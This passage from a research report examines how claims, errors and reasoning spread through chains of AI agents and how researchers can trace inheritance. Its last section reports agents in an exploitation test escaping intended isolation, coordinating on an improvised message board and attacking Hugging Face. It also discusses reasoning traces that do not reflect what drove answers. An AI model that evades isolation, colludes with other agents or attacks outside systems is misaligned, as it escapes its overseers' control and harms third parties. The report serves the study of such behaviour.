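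This can happen quickly. Suppose either defrosting (prior 0.8) or a leaking door seal (prior 0.2) explains the spikes. Each agent passes on one observation, which has a 90% chance of pointing to the explanation the agent believes and a 10% chance of pointing to the other. The first agent believes the door seal is the cause.

If the second agent receives an observation that points to the seal, its posterior for defrosting is

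0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 = 0.308

If the observation points to defrosting, the posterior is 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. The chance that the second agent adopts defrosting is therefore

0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973 = 0.37

The same arithmetic shows that an agent who already holds defrosting passes it on with probability 0.906. After two hops, the chance of defrosting is 0.374 × 0.906 + 0.626 × 0.374, which is 0.57. In general, after n hops it is

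0.8 × (1 − 0.532ⁿ)

which gives 0.68 after three hops, 0.74 after four and 0.8 in the limit. At that point the changes cancel out. Of 1,000 such chains, 800 hold defrosting and about 75 of them switch to the seal at each hop, while about 75 of the 200 that hold the seal switch the other way.

More reliable observations only slow the drift. If observations are right 99% of the time, the chance of defrosting is just 0.05 after one hop, but it still approaches 0.8 as the chain gets longer. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first learner's data are a single piece of information, while the prior acts again at every step.

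So even if the door seal is leaking and the first agent knows it, the final agent in 80% of such chains will still blame the defrost cycle. A researcher might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation, when it would only reflect what the agents expected before they read anything.

Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a "prior" as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a hypothesis. In this broad sense, it covers anything that makes a hypothesis easier to reach, including knowledge from other subjects and limits on memory. For an agent, it could include how often the manuals in its training data list defrosting as the cause.

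### When learners pick the most probable hypothesis

The result changes if learners always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior. With 90% reliable observations, one that points to the seal gives the seal a posterior of 0.69, so the agent adopts it. An observation that points to defrosting likewise leads the agent to adopt defrosting. Each agent therefore adopts whichever explanation its observation points to, and at each hop 10% of the chains holding either explanation switch to the other. The probability of each explanation settles at 0.5, and the prior does not affect this end point.

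When observations are only 70% reliable, the seal instead disappears at the first hop and never returns. Defrosting has the larger weight even when an observation points to the seal (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, against 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14), so every agent picks defrosting whatever it receives. The outcome changes at 80% reliability, where one observation exactly balances the prior.

Even a slight preference can become unanimous this way. With priors of 0.55 and 0.45 and observations that are 52% reliable, every agent after the first would choose the favoured explanation. *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) also shows that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases. So if nearly all chains end at the same point, that is poor evidence that any single agent strongly prefers it.

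Language models do not clearly sample explanations from the posterior or always choose the most probable one. At a temperature of 1, a model draws each token from its own probability distribution, which resembles sampling. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable token, which resembles choosing the most probable explanation. But the model chooses one token at a time, and the most probable next token may not belong to the most probable explanation.

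Several other assumptions are doubtful. One is that all learners have the same prior. Different models in a chain won't, and even copies of one model may have different priors if their instructions differ. Another is that learners know how reliable their predecessors' data are, but an agent that reads "defrosting is the likely cause" doesn't know how often such notes are wrong.

The biggest difference is that Griffiths and Kalish's learners see examples and have to infer the hypothesis behind them, while an agent usually receives the conclusion in words and can copy it. If every agent copies perfectly, every claim is what Griffiths and Kalish call a sink, a state that the chain never leaves once it enters, so the claim at the end of the chain depends entirely on the claim at the start.

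Perez and colleagues considered this framework for their telephone games but did not want to assume that language models have priors in the same way that people do, so they instead defined attractors from the texts alone. The theory still suggests a useful experiment, which is to start chains from opposite claims. If the chains end with the same claim, something other than the original note determines the outcome.

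### Early evidence of drift in language models

Perez and colleagues ran the first large test for such drift in 2024, with 1,800 chains of 50 steps. Their fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and text property. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and soon fell almost to zero. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama model shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. The researchers could compare two models before and after fine-tuning. In both, the fine-tuned version settled on shorter texts that were harder to read, so part of the drift comes from fine-tuning.

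Looking at a single step could also mislead someone choosing between models. In one condition, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama model's at first, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. These are all properties of whole texts, though, and a note could keep its length, tone and reading level while its diagnosis changed from defrosting to the door seal.

### Confidence can fall as well as grow

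In their Study 2, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether every claim becomes more confident as agents pass it on, as one might expect given that hedges tend to disappear before facts. They wrote ten texts of about 55 to 60 words on whether artificial sweeteners help people manage their weight. The wording ranged from calling the link speculative to calling it a mathematical fact. They ran each text through 100 chains, set up as for the news article, and scored its assertiveness at every tenth hop from 0 (highly hedged) to 10 (absolute certainty).

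The original texts' confidence scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 hops, all ten averaged close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest average had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60. The four hedged texts started below 4.4 and gained between 0.51 and 1.78 points, while the five assertive ones started above it and lost between 1.29 and 2.60.

The end point is fairly cautious, only a little more confident than the hedged texts. One of those texts reports that swapping sugar for sweeteners "typically facilitates a reduction in calorie intake".

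Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that transmission reduces overconfidence more than excessive hedging, because the three most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average and the two most hedged gained 1.70. But the assertive texts also started further from 4.4. The most assertive was 2.8 points above it, and the most hedged was 2.0 points below. An equally strong pull toward 4.4 from both sides would produce much the same numbers.

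They also describe the factual content of the ten texts as identical, which isn't quite right. The most extreme text claims that sweeteners have eliminated the need for sugar entirely and that anyone who doubts them is deluded. The hedged texts contain nothing like this. An agent that drops those claims makes the text less assertive without softening the claims that remain. To distinguish removal from softening, the researchers would have to score the same claim at each hop.

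Because the experiment covered only one topic, it's also unclear what the 4.4 represents. It could be a general style that the model adopts for any subject, or roughly how firmly it would state this particular claim, since its training data probably included a lot about sweeteners. Running the same experiment with a well-established claim and a very doubtful one would help distinguish these explanations. If both ended near 4.4, the model would be stating claims equally firmly despite the difference in evidence. If they ended far apart, what it had learned about each subject would be a better explanation.

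A small difference due to the starting point also remained after 100 hops, when texts that began as assertive averaged 4.54 and those that began as hedged averaged 4.29. In a chain that met Griffiths and Kalish's conditions and moved as fast as the door-seal example, this difference would have disappeared by then. Perhaps the texts settled into slightly different wordings that later agents copied.

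This study is compatible with the evidence on lost hedges. Kwon's models worked under a tight word limit, and dropping a short aside was an easy way to save space. The sweetener chains had no length limit, so an agent had room to write "may help" instead of "helps". Scores for whole texts can also miss changes in individual claims. A note might lose the "may" from one sentence and an exaggeration from another and end with the same score.

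For the cold store, this suggests that "probably" in F3 has a reasonable chance of lasting if there is enough room, because it is already moderate. Later agents might tone down a first note that claimed "defrosting is beyond doubt the cause". A change like the third agent's "is causing the spikes" is to be expected when space is short.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also asked people to rate the sweetener texts. After transmission, credibility on a seven-point scale rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one, even though the assertive text had become more cautious. Readers' willingness to use sweeteners did not increase for either text.

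The last hop, from an agent to a person, can alter a text more than all the earlier hops combined. In a further study, Ghafouri and Ferrara sent social media posts with different emotions through the same kind of chain. After 100 hops, 96% of the anxious posts were still mainly anxious. After one more agent rewrote them for a human reader, only 27% were, and 55% had become hopeful. These were personal posts about changing jobs, so the figures are weak evidence about technical reports. But someone who traces a chain only to the last message between agents could miss a warning that becomes reassurance in the version a person reads.

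### False figures in a financial report

Every agent in the telephone games has the same task, but Singh and Pawar studied agents with four different roles, three of which involve changing the text. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios from them, and a Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words. A Reviewer then checks the report for internal consistency, but only the Researcher sees the filings.

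Singh and Pawar planted their 346 errors in the Researcher's output for 140 questions. They raised or lowered amounts of money and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

In one paper's example of an expected failure, the Researcher's text puts a company's costs at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the false number to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%, and the Writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption. The report is coherent, and the Reviewer approves it without a source that could expose the error.

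Singh and Pawar had GPT-4o look for such errors by reading each agent's output, without the filings, and flagging anything suspicious. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the Researcher's output, 60.4% in the Analyst's, 53.2% in the Writer's and 50.9% in the Reviewer's. The biggest drop came between the Researcher and the Analyst, where raw figures became calculated ones. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones did better, but its rate also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. In the final reports, 23.7% of the errors escaped both.

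Singh and Pawar conclude that every error was detectable at the start and that the pipeline made some of them invisible. This is nearly but not exactly true, since the two methods combined had a first-stage detection rate of 97.7% in their table. They report no false-alarm rate for the judge, so the detection rates alone can't show how useful it was.

### Hidden errors and missing errors

A falling detection rate has two possible causes. The error may still be in the text but be harder to recognise, or it may have dropped out of the text altogether. Singh and Pawar divided by all 346 errors at every stage, so both causes lower their figures. If the judge flags only errors that are still there, then

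detection rate = share of errors present × share of those that the judge catches

They measured presence in a second pipeline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o-mini for the agents. One version had no checks, and another had a check at every handoff.

| Measurement | Researcher | Analyst | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's detection rate, first pipeline | 72.0% | 60.4% | 53.2% | 50.9% |
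| Errors present, second pipeline, no checks | 96.8% | 92.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
| Errors present, second pipeline, check at every handoff | 96.8% | 70.2% | 24.6% | 16.2% |

Without any checks, 39.3% of the errors were no longer recognisable in the final report. If the first pipeline lost errors at the same rate, dividing the first row by the second shows that the judge would have caught 74% of the errors present in the Researcher's output and 84% of those in the Reviewer's. The surviving errors would then have become slightly easier to catch.

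This calculation is only an illustration, because the two pipelines used different models and the judge could flag a miscalculated growth rate even after the original number was gone. Still, it shows that the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% does not prove the errors became better hidden. The 23.7% that escaped both methods does not prove this either, because some of those errors may have disappeared.

Presence is also hard to measure, because the software searched for the false number itself, allowing a difference of 2%, and an error can remain after the number is gone. Suppose a log covers seven nights, with no more than one spike per night, and someone changes F1 from three spikes to four. If a later agent writes "the temperature spikes on most nights", the error remains without the word "four", because three nights out of seven are not most. A search for the number would count this as a success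 for the chain.

To separate these cases, a researcher could have people sort the notes at each stage by whether they contain the false number, something derived from it, or neither. The researcher would then need to report the judge's detection rate for each group. The judge should also read the notes from unaltered chains, to measure its false alarm rate.

### Checking at every handoff or only at the end

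The second pipeline also had a version with a single check after the Reviewer. In each check, a program compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones. When it found a false number at a handoff, it marked the error and passed a correction to the next agent. Without checks, 60.7% of the false numbers remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 16.2% with a check at every handoff.

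The check at the end couldn't change anything because no agent was left to make corrections, so the difference between 60.7% and 58.4% probably reflects random variation between runs. Singh and Pawar present the results as evidence that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but the comparison with 16.2% is between a system that corrects errors and one that only records them. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back to the Writer with the correct figures.

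The experiment shows that correcting numbers along the way can work well when the right ones are available. The handoff checks marked a correct value as false in only 1 of 266 interventions. But in 32.7% of the cases they caught, the next agents removed the false figure without supplying the right one. The finished reports also scored lower for internal consistency, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 for the check at the end. The evaluator could not see the correct figures, so it could penalise a gap in the report but could not reward the absence of a false number.

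### Why the Markov model falls short

Singh and Pawar describe the whole process as a Markov chain. An error starts as a raw fact, becomes a derived figure, then part of a narrative, and finally invisible. They took the probability of escaping each check from the pipeline with checks at every handoff, where it was 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these gives the predicted survival:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

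The measured figure was 16.2%. They attribute the difference to errors that the checks missed because an agent had rounded or reformatted the number.

The larger problem is that the three checks are not independent. If they were, the product would equal the share of errors that escape all three, but Singh and Pawar measured that share at 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. The first check caught 75.4% of errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the second and third added only 1.5 percentage points. If the second check had been independent, it alone would have caught about half of the remaining 24.6%.

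Most of the errors it caught must therefore have been ones the first check had already found. An error that got past the first check had a 94% chance of getting past the other two (23.1/24.6), compared with 43% under the model. The program will probably fail every time on a number in a format it can't read. Survival curves that mix durable and fragile fragments have the same problem.

The escape probabilities also count errors that were no longer in the text along with those a check missed. At the third check, only 24.6% of the 346 errors were still present, and the check caught 10.7% of the 346. If a check can catch only what is present, the three checks caught 78%, 74% and 43% of the errors still in the text. Singh and Pawar interpret the third check's escape probability of 89.3% as a sign that nearly 90% of the errors had become almost impossible to recover. Errors in the Writer's prose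 were harder to catch, but much less so than that figure suggests.

An error missed at one stage can still be caught later. In the first pipeline, the two detection methods together missed 30 errors at one stage but caught them at a later one.

An error can escape every check and still disappear before the end. The formula would predict 100% survival in a pipeline without checks, but the measured figure was 60.7%. A rough alternative assumes that the 23.1% of errors that escaped every check disappeared at the same rate as errors in the unchecked pipeline. That gives 0.231 × 0.607, or 14%, which is closer to 16.2%. The remaining two points could be errors that a check caught but no agent removed. This estimate too rests on an untested assumption, since errors that escape a check may be more or less durable than the rest.

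Singh and Pawar's main advice, to put the first check right after the Researcher, is still reasonable, because that check found nearly everything the checks found overall. Their results can't show how well a later check would do by itself, because later checks always worked on text that earlier corrections had changed. Running the pipeline three more times, with a single check in a different place each time, would show this.

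## Telling inheritance from independent rediscovery

Suppose the fourth successor in the cold store writes F3, that defrosting is probably causing the spikes. It may have inherited F3 through the chain. But if the note it read still contained F1 and F2, it could have worked out F3 itself, and if it runs the same model as the first agent, it would probably use similar wording. *Rediscovery*, in which a later agent works out a fragment itself or takes it from a shared source, is the main confound in tracing reasoning.

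A researcher can't tell inheritance from independent rediscovery using a match or a log, and a marker phrase helps only as long as agents keep repeating it. The researcher therefore needs control chains in which no agent passed F3 on.

### The inherited share

The *inherited share* compares how often a fragment appears downstream with and without transmission:

inherited share = rate when passed on − rate when deleted upstream

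If F3 appears in 70% of normal chains and 55% of deletion chains, the difference of 15 percentage points is due to transmission. A researcher who looked only at the normal chains would have attributed all 70 points to transmission.

With 40 chains per condition, the 95% margin of error on this difference is about 21 points, so the result would be compatible with no transmission. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points takes about 160 chains per condition.

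The 15 points measure how much F3 depends on being passed on. They don't measure how often agents copy it, because an agent that sees F3 may well copy a sentence it would otherwise have inferred. They also don't identify the particular chains in which transmission mattered. If reading F3 never stops an agent from writing it, transmission led to F3 being written in 15 of every 100 chains. But some agents may leave out F3 because the note already covers it. In that case, transmission could have led to F3 being written in as many as 45 of every 100 chains and prevented it in as many as 30, for the same net difference of 15.

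The inherited share also falls faster along a chain than the survival rate does. Suppose an agent that reads F3 restates it 90% of the time, and an agent that reads a note without F3 works it out 20% of the time. Once an agent rediscovers F3, later agents can inherit that copy.

| | After one hop | After four hops |
|---|---|---|
| F3 present in normal chains | 90% | 75% |
| F3 present in deletion chains | 20% | 51% |
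| Inherited share | 70 points | 24 points |

Each hop multiplies the inherited share by 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. After four hops, F3 still appears often in the normal chains, but most of them would have contained it even without inheriting it.

The matcher also needs checking on notes from both kinds of chain, because an agent that works out F3 for itself may word it less like the original than an agent that copies it. If the matcher misses more of the independently derived versions than the copied ones, the estimate of the inherited share will be too high.

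### Deleting every copy

Deleting F3 shortens the note and leaves more room for everything else. To avoid this, the researcher can replace F3 with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. For example, F3 is 43 characters long, as is "The warehouse is on the north side of town."

F5 is harder to handle because "Move defrosting to 04:00 and compare" implies that somebody suspects the defrosting. If the researcher deletes only F3, the result shows how much that explicit sentence adds to the hint in F5. To measure the effect of the whole diagnosis, the researcher has to delete both F3 and F5.

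The deletion must also happen before the first successor reads the note, and every later hop has to run again. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which is about erasing messages from a model's conversation history, gives a strict rule for this. It counts a message as tainted if the model wrote it with the deleted message in its context, or with another tainted message there. In a transmission chain, that covers every note after the first. Cutting F3 out of the third note would leave other sentences that earlier agents may have written because of it. (The rule identifies where influence was possible, so some tainted messages will owe nothing to the deleted one.)

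Several agents in a network may make the same claim. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) measured how much this matters in a meeting-scheduling task where some agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. For 220 cases in which other agents had accepted the claim, the study queried those agents again with different messages removed.

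| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The one scored as most necessary | 50% |
| The set chosen by the study's method, 8.2 on average | 2% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 41% |

Conversations had 16.8 messages on average, so the chosen set was about half of each conversation. The random removals rule out shortening alone as the explanation. Deleting only the most necessary message would suggest that the false claim had an effect of 8 points, when the repeated claims together accounted for about 56. Similarly, if agent D reads F3 in notes from both B and C, deleting it from B's note alone may change nothing.

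### Opposite claims, swaps and arbitrary facts

The model can fill the gap left by a deletion, so the researcher can instead replace F3 with an opposing claim, such as "A leaking door seal is therefore probably the cause." Agents that read about spikes at defrosting time will rarely suggest the door seal on their own, so its appearance downstream is good evidence of transmission. This evidence is only about the replacement, however, and agents might more readily pass on a claim that fits F1 and F2 than one that doesn't.

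*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested how replacing an incoming message affects the receiver's answer. It reversed the message's conclusion but kept its citations and step-by-step format, and left the receiver's own evidence unchanged. In all 11 combinations of receiver and benchmark, turning a correct conclusion into a wrong one lowered accuracy, and correcting a wrong one restored it. A stricter version changed only the final answer line and one sentence stating the conclusion. This had a statistically significant effect in four of nine combinations, though the effects in the other five may have been too small for the test to detect. Changing the conclusion alone can therefore be enough to change an answer, but the reasoning around it seems to contribute much of the effect.

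Swapping notes between chains is useful when agents have material of their own, such as files from earlier work. If an agent's output changes with the note it receives and not with its files, the note is the source. A swap would add little in the base chain, because a successor there has only the note.

Using facts that nobody could work out, such as the replacement sensor's serial number, also reduces rediscovery. The deletion rate is then close to zero, so almost all survival is inheritance. Liu's invented worlds come close to this, since the reference model almost never reached the goal without a note. But serial numbers test copying, and agents may treat inferences differently. A compromise is to make an inference depend on an arbitrary premise. If the note says that this site's engineers ignore any spike during a shift change, an agent can reach the right conclusion only by inheriting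 that rule or the conclusion itself.

The HiddenBench tasks in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also include evidence that a receiver can get only from another agent. The senders often restated this evidence badly, adding a verdict, for instance, or attaching it to the wrong option. Compared with the original evidence sentence, the sender's version lowered accuracy by 35 to 51 points. A paraphrase by a model changed it by at most 2 points. Rewording by itself therefore did little harm, and most of the damage came from what the senders had added or changed. (The study checked the paraphrases for length and numbers but not for meaning.)

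A researcher who has only the finished outputs must look for inheritance in their agreement. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, paired four models that wrote reasoning with seven that read it. The readers gave the same answer as the writers 80.5% to 96.6% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Like philologists who trace manuscripts by their common errors, Aggarwal and colleagues treat agreement on a wrong answer as better evidence of inheritance than agreement on a right one. This argument is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where two models may independently choose the same wrong option. The published rates also combine right and wrong answers.

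### Reasoning or just the answer

An agent may inherit a fragment without it affecting the agent's decision. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reasoning that Travels* by giving reasoning traces from three stronger models (the providers) to four weaker ones (the receivers). They cut each trace into ten segments and gave the receiver the first segment, then the first two, and so on. In one mode the receiver had to answer at once, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first.

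With complete traces, the receivers scored within 0.2 points of the providers on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Unaided, they had solved only 16% to 46% of these problems. When receivers had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the trace had stated the answer, so they were mostly reading it from the trace rather than following the reasoning.

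Other tasks gave different results. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, 64.4% of the first correct answers under the same rule came before the trace had stated the answer. The receivers also differed in accuracy before they saw any of the trace. Their own knowledge therefore explains much of their success. In ZebraLogic's puzzles, where the answer is a grid of many entries, receivers had seen an average of 82.8% of the correct entries when they first got the whole grid right.

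Receivers that could continue reasoning did much better with partial traces. On AIME, 88.11% of their first correct answers came before the trace gave the answer. That figure doesn't measure how often they inherited a solution, because it includes problems they could have solved alone. The researchers also examined 494 cases in which the receiver had failed without the trace but succeeded before the answer appeared. In about half of them, the trace had supplied a general approach, and in most of the rest, an intermediate result. These cases are better evidence that the reasoning itself helped, though some successes could still be luck, since the receiver got a new attempt with every added segment.

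The figures from Aggarwal and colleagues may be a sign of the same problem. On arithmetic questions, the smallest reader matched the writer's answer 96% of the time, which leaves about 53 mismatches in 1,319 questions. Yet on 833 of those questions, all of which the writers had answered correctly, correct traces failed to repair about 285 of the reader's mistakes. Identical prompts could not have produced both figures. The traces in the repair test may have lacked the line stating the final answer.

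*CoT-X* (2025) compresses one model's reasoning so that a cheaper model can use it. On Japanese medical licensing questions, compression improved accuracy by up to 40.5% over cutting the trace off at the same length. At the tightest length limit, the compressed version keeps the conclusion and key evidence, while a cut-off trace keeps only the beginning, so part of the gain may come from telling the second model the answer.

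To measure what one step contributes, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, define the *potential* of a partial trace:

potential = P(correct final answer | question and trace so far)

The potential of a partial trace is estimated by having the model finish it 128 times and counting the correct answers. The effect of a step is the potential just after it minus the potential just before. If the potential stays flat, the model can usually produce that step by itself, so the measure takes rediscovery into account. A step that leaves the potential flat may still be necessary, as with a long multiplication that the model always gets right but has to write down.

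Bachmann and colleagues found that the first 20% of a stronger model's trace was enough for a weaker model to solve some competition problems it had previously failed. This worked even when the two models came from different developers. For a cold-store note, the researcher would measure a decision, such as whether the next agent recommends checking the sensor, instead of whether the final answer is correct.

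### Changing a trace partway through

A more direct test is to alter a trace while the model is still reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata did this to nine open-weight models at five points in each trace. In some trials they inserted a false mathematical fact, a wrong step, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the opening of an unrelated trace. In others they filled a step with random characters, had another model write a correct step, or paraphrased the trace so far. The model then continued from the altered text eight times, and they counted it as recovered if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

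The models nearly always recovered. After one false statement about multiplying by nine, a model wrote that this was "not quite right" and went back to the problem. A false fragment can therefore remain in the text without changing the final answer. But the question was still in the prompt, and the researchers had kept only problems that all the models could solve. A cold-store agent that reads "four spikes" without access to the log can't recover this way.

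Looking only at answers also misses effects on the reasoning. The Wikipedia paragraph made the traces 53% to 665% longer, depending on the model, even though most answers stayed correct.

Paraphrasing reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was meant to be harmless. It also reduced expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces questioned what came before, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. Seven of the nine models also wrote shorter traces. The researchers conclude that doubt helps models catch mistakes. If so, a chain that strips out qualifiers could make later agents less careful as well as more certain.

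This interpretation needs some caution because the paraphrase rewrote the whole trace up to that point, while the other changes affected only one step. Adding the word "Wait" after a paraphrase raised recovery on logic problems by up to 3 points. It helped about as much after a Wikipedia paragraph, so the gain doesn't show that lost doubt is the cause.

The researchers also had a different model continue the trace after the change. The strongest of the three models tested recovered in 97% to 99% of cases and the weakest in 65% to 67%, regardless of which model had written the first 30% of the trace. An inherited error may therefore do much more damage with one receiving model than with another, so the result for one model can't be assumed to hold for the others.

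### Old notes and fresh reasoning

An agent that receives reasoning usually also does some of its own. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated received reasoning from the agent's own. Their agent had to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. Occasionally, an announcement named a file whose lock had changed but did not give the new setting, so the agent had to work it out from the history.

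Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock. When the model reasoned before each action, the rate fell to about 2%, and keeping its earlier reasoning in the prompt lowered it by only another 0.5 percentage points. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, showed the same pattern less clearly. Filling the space with one dot per reasoning token didn't help, so the benefit depended on the content of the reasoning.

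Old notes helped the agent when it could not reason afresh, but they also misled it. In 75 cases, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when it had its notes and in 10 when it didn't. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still moved the locked file in 21.

These results apply best to agents that can consult the original evidence, because the prompt always included the complete list of events. Mouseli and Moayedi say that old reasoning may matter more when a summary has replaced the observations, as it has in the cold store.

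They also swapped reasoning between histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and the supplied reasoning influenced Qwen3-8B's actions more than the history did. Across 114 pairs, the model never moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45).

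Yet when the researchers edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair. The rest of the trace still contained a plan, and the agent seems to have followed that. A tracer who tested only the lock sentences would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning had no influence. The cold-store note has the same weakness, because an agent may follow F5 whatever F3 says. (When a lock had changed since the opening description, swapping reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.)

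### Text without influence, influence without text

A model can also write reasons that contribute nothing to its answer. This is hard to check in ordinary prose, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used generated arithmetic problems for which a program can verify every step. They trained small models from scratch on valid traces only. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in training, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. On problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. The program could detect slightly more than half of those invalid traces only by comparing them with the problem.

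Other models, trained on traces from unrelated problems, answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly while writing traces about something else. Models trained to answer without a trace scored 88%, so the 82% is not evidence that the irrelevant traces helped.

A third set of models was trained on traces in which the first 30% of sentences were a random jumble. None of their traces passed the check, but the models still scored 75% on 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for models without traces. The last part of each trace was intact, and the jumble still contained the names and numbers, so a trace can be useful without being a valid argument.

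The models had only 124 million parameters, and the study measured whether traces were valid, not whether they were *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what led to the answer. An invalid trace can be faithful if the calculation that led to the answer was itself wrong. But the results are a good reason not to treat a sensible-looking F3 as proof of how an agent reached its recommendation. Bachmann and colleagues found that larger models sometimes reached a correct answer at the very end of a trace that had made no progress towards it. In one trace, the model wrote that its reasoning didn't support the answer.

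In the opposite case, influence leaves no matching text. Chen and colleagues found in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) that something can affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. If the second agent in a chain read F4 and recommended a sensor check because of it, but never mentioned the replacement sensor, a matcher would record F4 as lost.

Subliminal learning, described in 2025, is an extreme case from training. A model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, generates lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists can acquire the preference, even though owls appear nowhere in them. The effect depended on the two models having the same or a very similar starting point. Because a handoff, unlike training, does not change a model's weights, this is not evidence that notes between agents carry hidden preferences. But it does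 show that one model can pass something to another that is not visible in the text.

### Choosing a test for the cold store

The right control depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Change to the chain | Claim that a clear difference supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Delete F3, compare notes | F3 appears more often because the first agent passed it on | which particular copies were inherited |
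| Replace F3 with the door seal | Successors take up a diagnosis from the note | how readily they take up F3 itself |
| Swap notes between agents with their own files | The output depends on the note | which part of the note matters |
| Add a random serial number | A later agent got the number through the chain | whether inferences travel as well |
| Delete F3, compare decisions | F3 affected what the agents did | whether their stated reasons describe how |

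Comparing notes and comparing decisions can give different results. In an invented example, deleting F3 lowers the share of final notes that mention it from 70% to 55%, but 90% of agents still move the defrosting. The first agent's reason reached some of the later notes without affecting the schedule, probably because F5 was enough reason to move the defrosting.

For F4, the difference might go the other way. Suppose 40% of final agents recommend a sensor check when the first note contains F4, and 10% do when the researcher deletes it. Then F4 caused a check in at least 30% of chains. If a careful coder finds any trace of F4 in only 25% of the final notes, then in at least 5% of chains the doubt about the sensor changed the final agent's advice but is missing from its note.

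## Reasoning that spread among agents outside controlled experiments

In the cold-store design, the researcher decides what the first note contains, who reads it and what else each reader can see. Nobody made these decisions in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. In this test, an agent attacks a program through one specified weakness and retrieves a secret string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

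In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what these agents did and the reasons the agents gave for it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Over six days at OpenAI, they had access to the agents' messages and the reasoning traces of the agents that wrote and read them.

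Outsiders can usually study only the agents' messages. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki. The agents that wrote them identified themselves as OpenAI's and were apparently a separate group. Anyone can download the posts and trace a phrase from one to another, but the posts don't show which others an agent read or how it interpreted them.

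### Linking messages to agents

The investigators worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board's roughly 1.2 million entries, most of them file fragments, came to about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, often over many millions of tokens.

To connect the two, they had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, go through every transcript one context window at a time. In each window, it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. They then matched the writes with the reads to draw arrows from one agent to another. A message counted as read only if the agent had done something with it, so the data leave out agents that saw a message and ignored it, and nobody can calculate a growth factor for the board without them.

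The transcripts also didn't record when individual actions happened, and tracing reasoning between agents requires knowing which text came first. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, and estimates in long stretches without one could be hours off.

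The investigators then checked whether their dataset was missing any agents that had written messages. They drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and traced six more to an agent without finding the action. One message remained unexplained. The investigators conclude that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since one failure in 100 is compatible with up to about 5% of messages coming from missing agents. The check also could not detect missing agents that read the board without posting, because they left no messages to sample.

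In an earlier version of this check, the investigators could find the author of only three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack. They had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A lineage graph built from those transcripts would have lacked most of its parents. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it chose by a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

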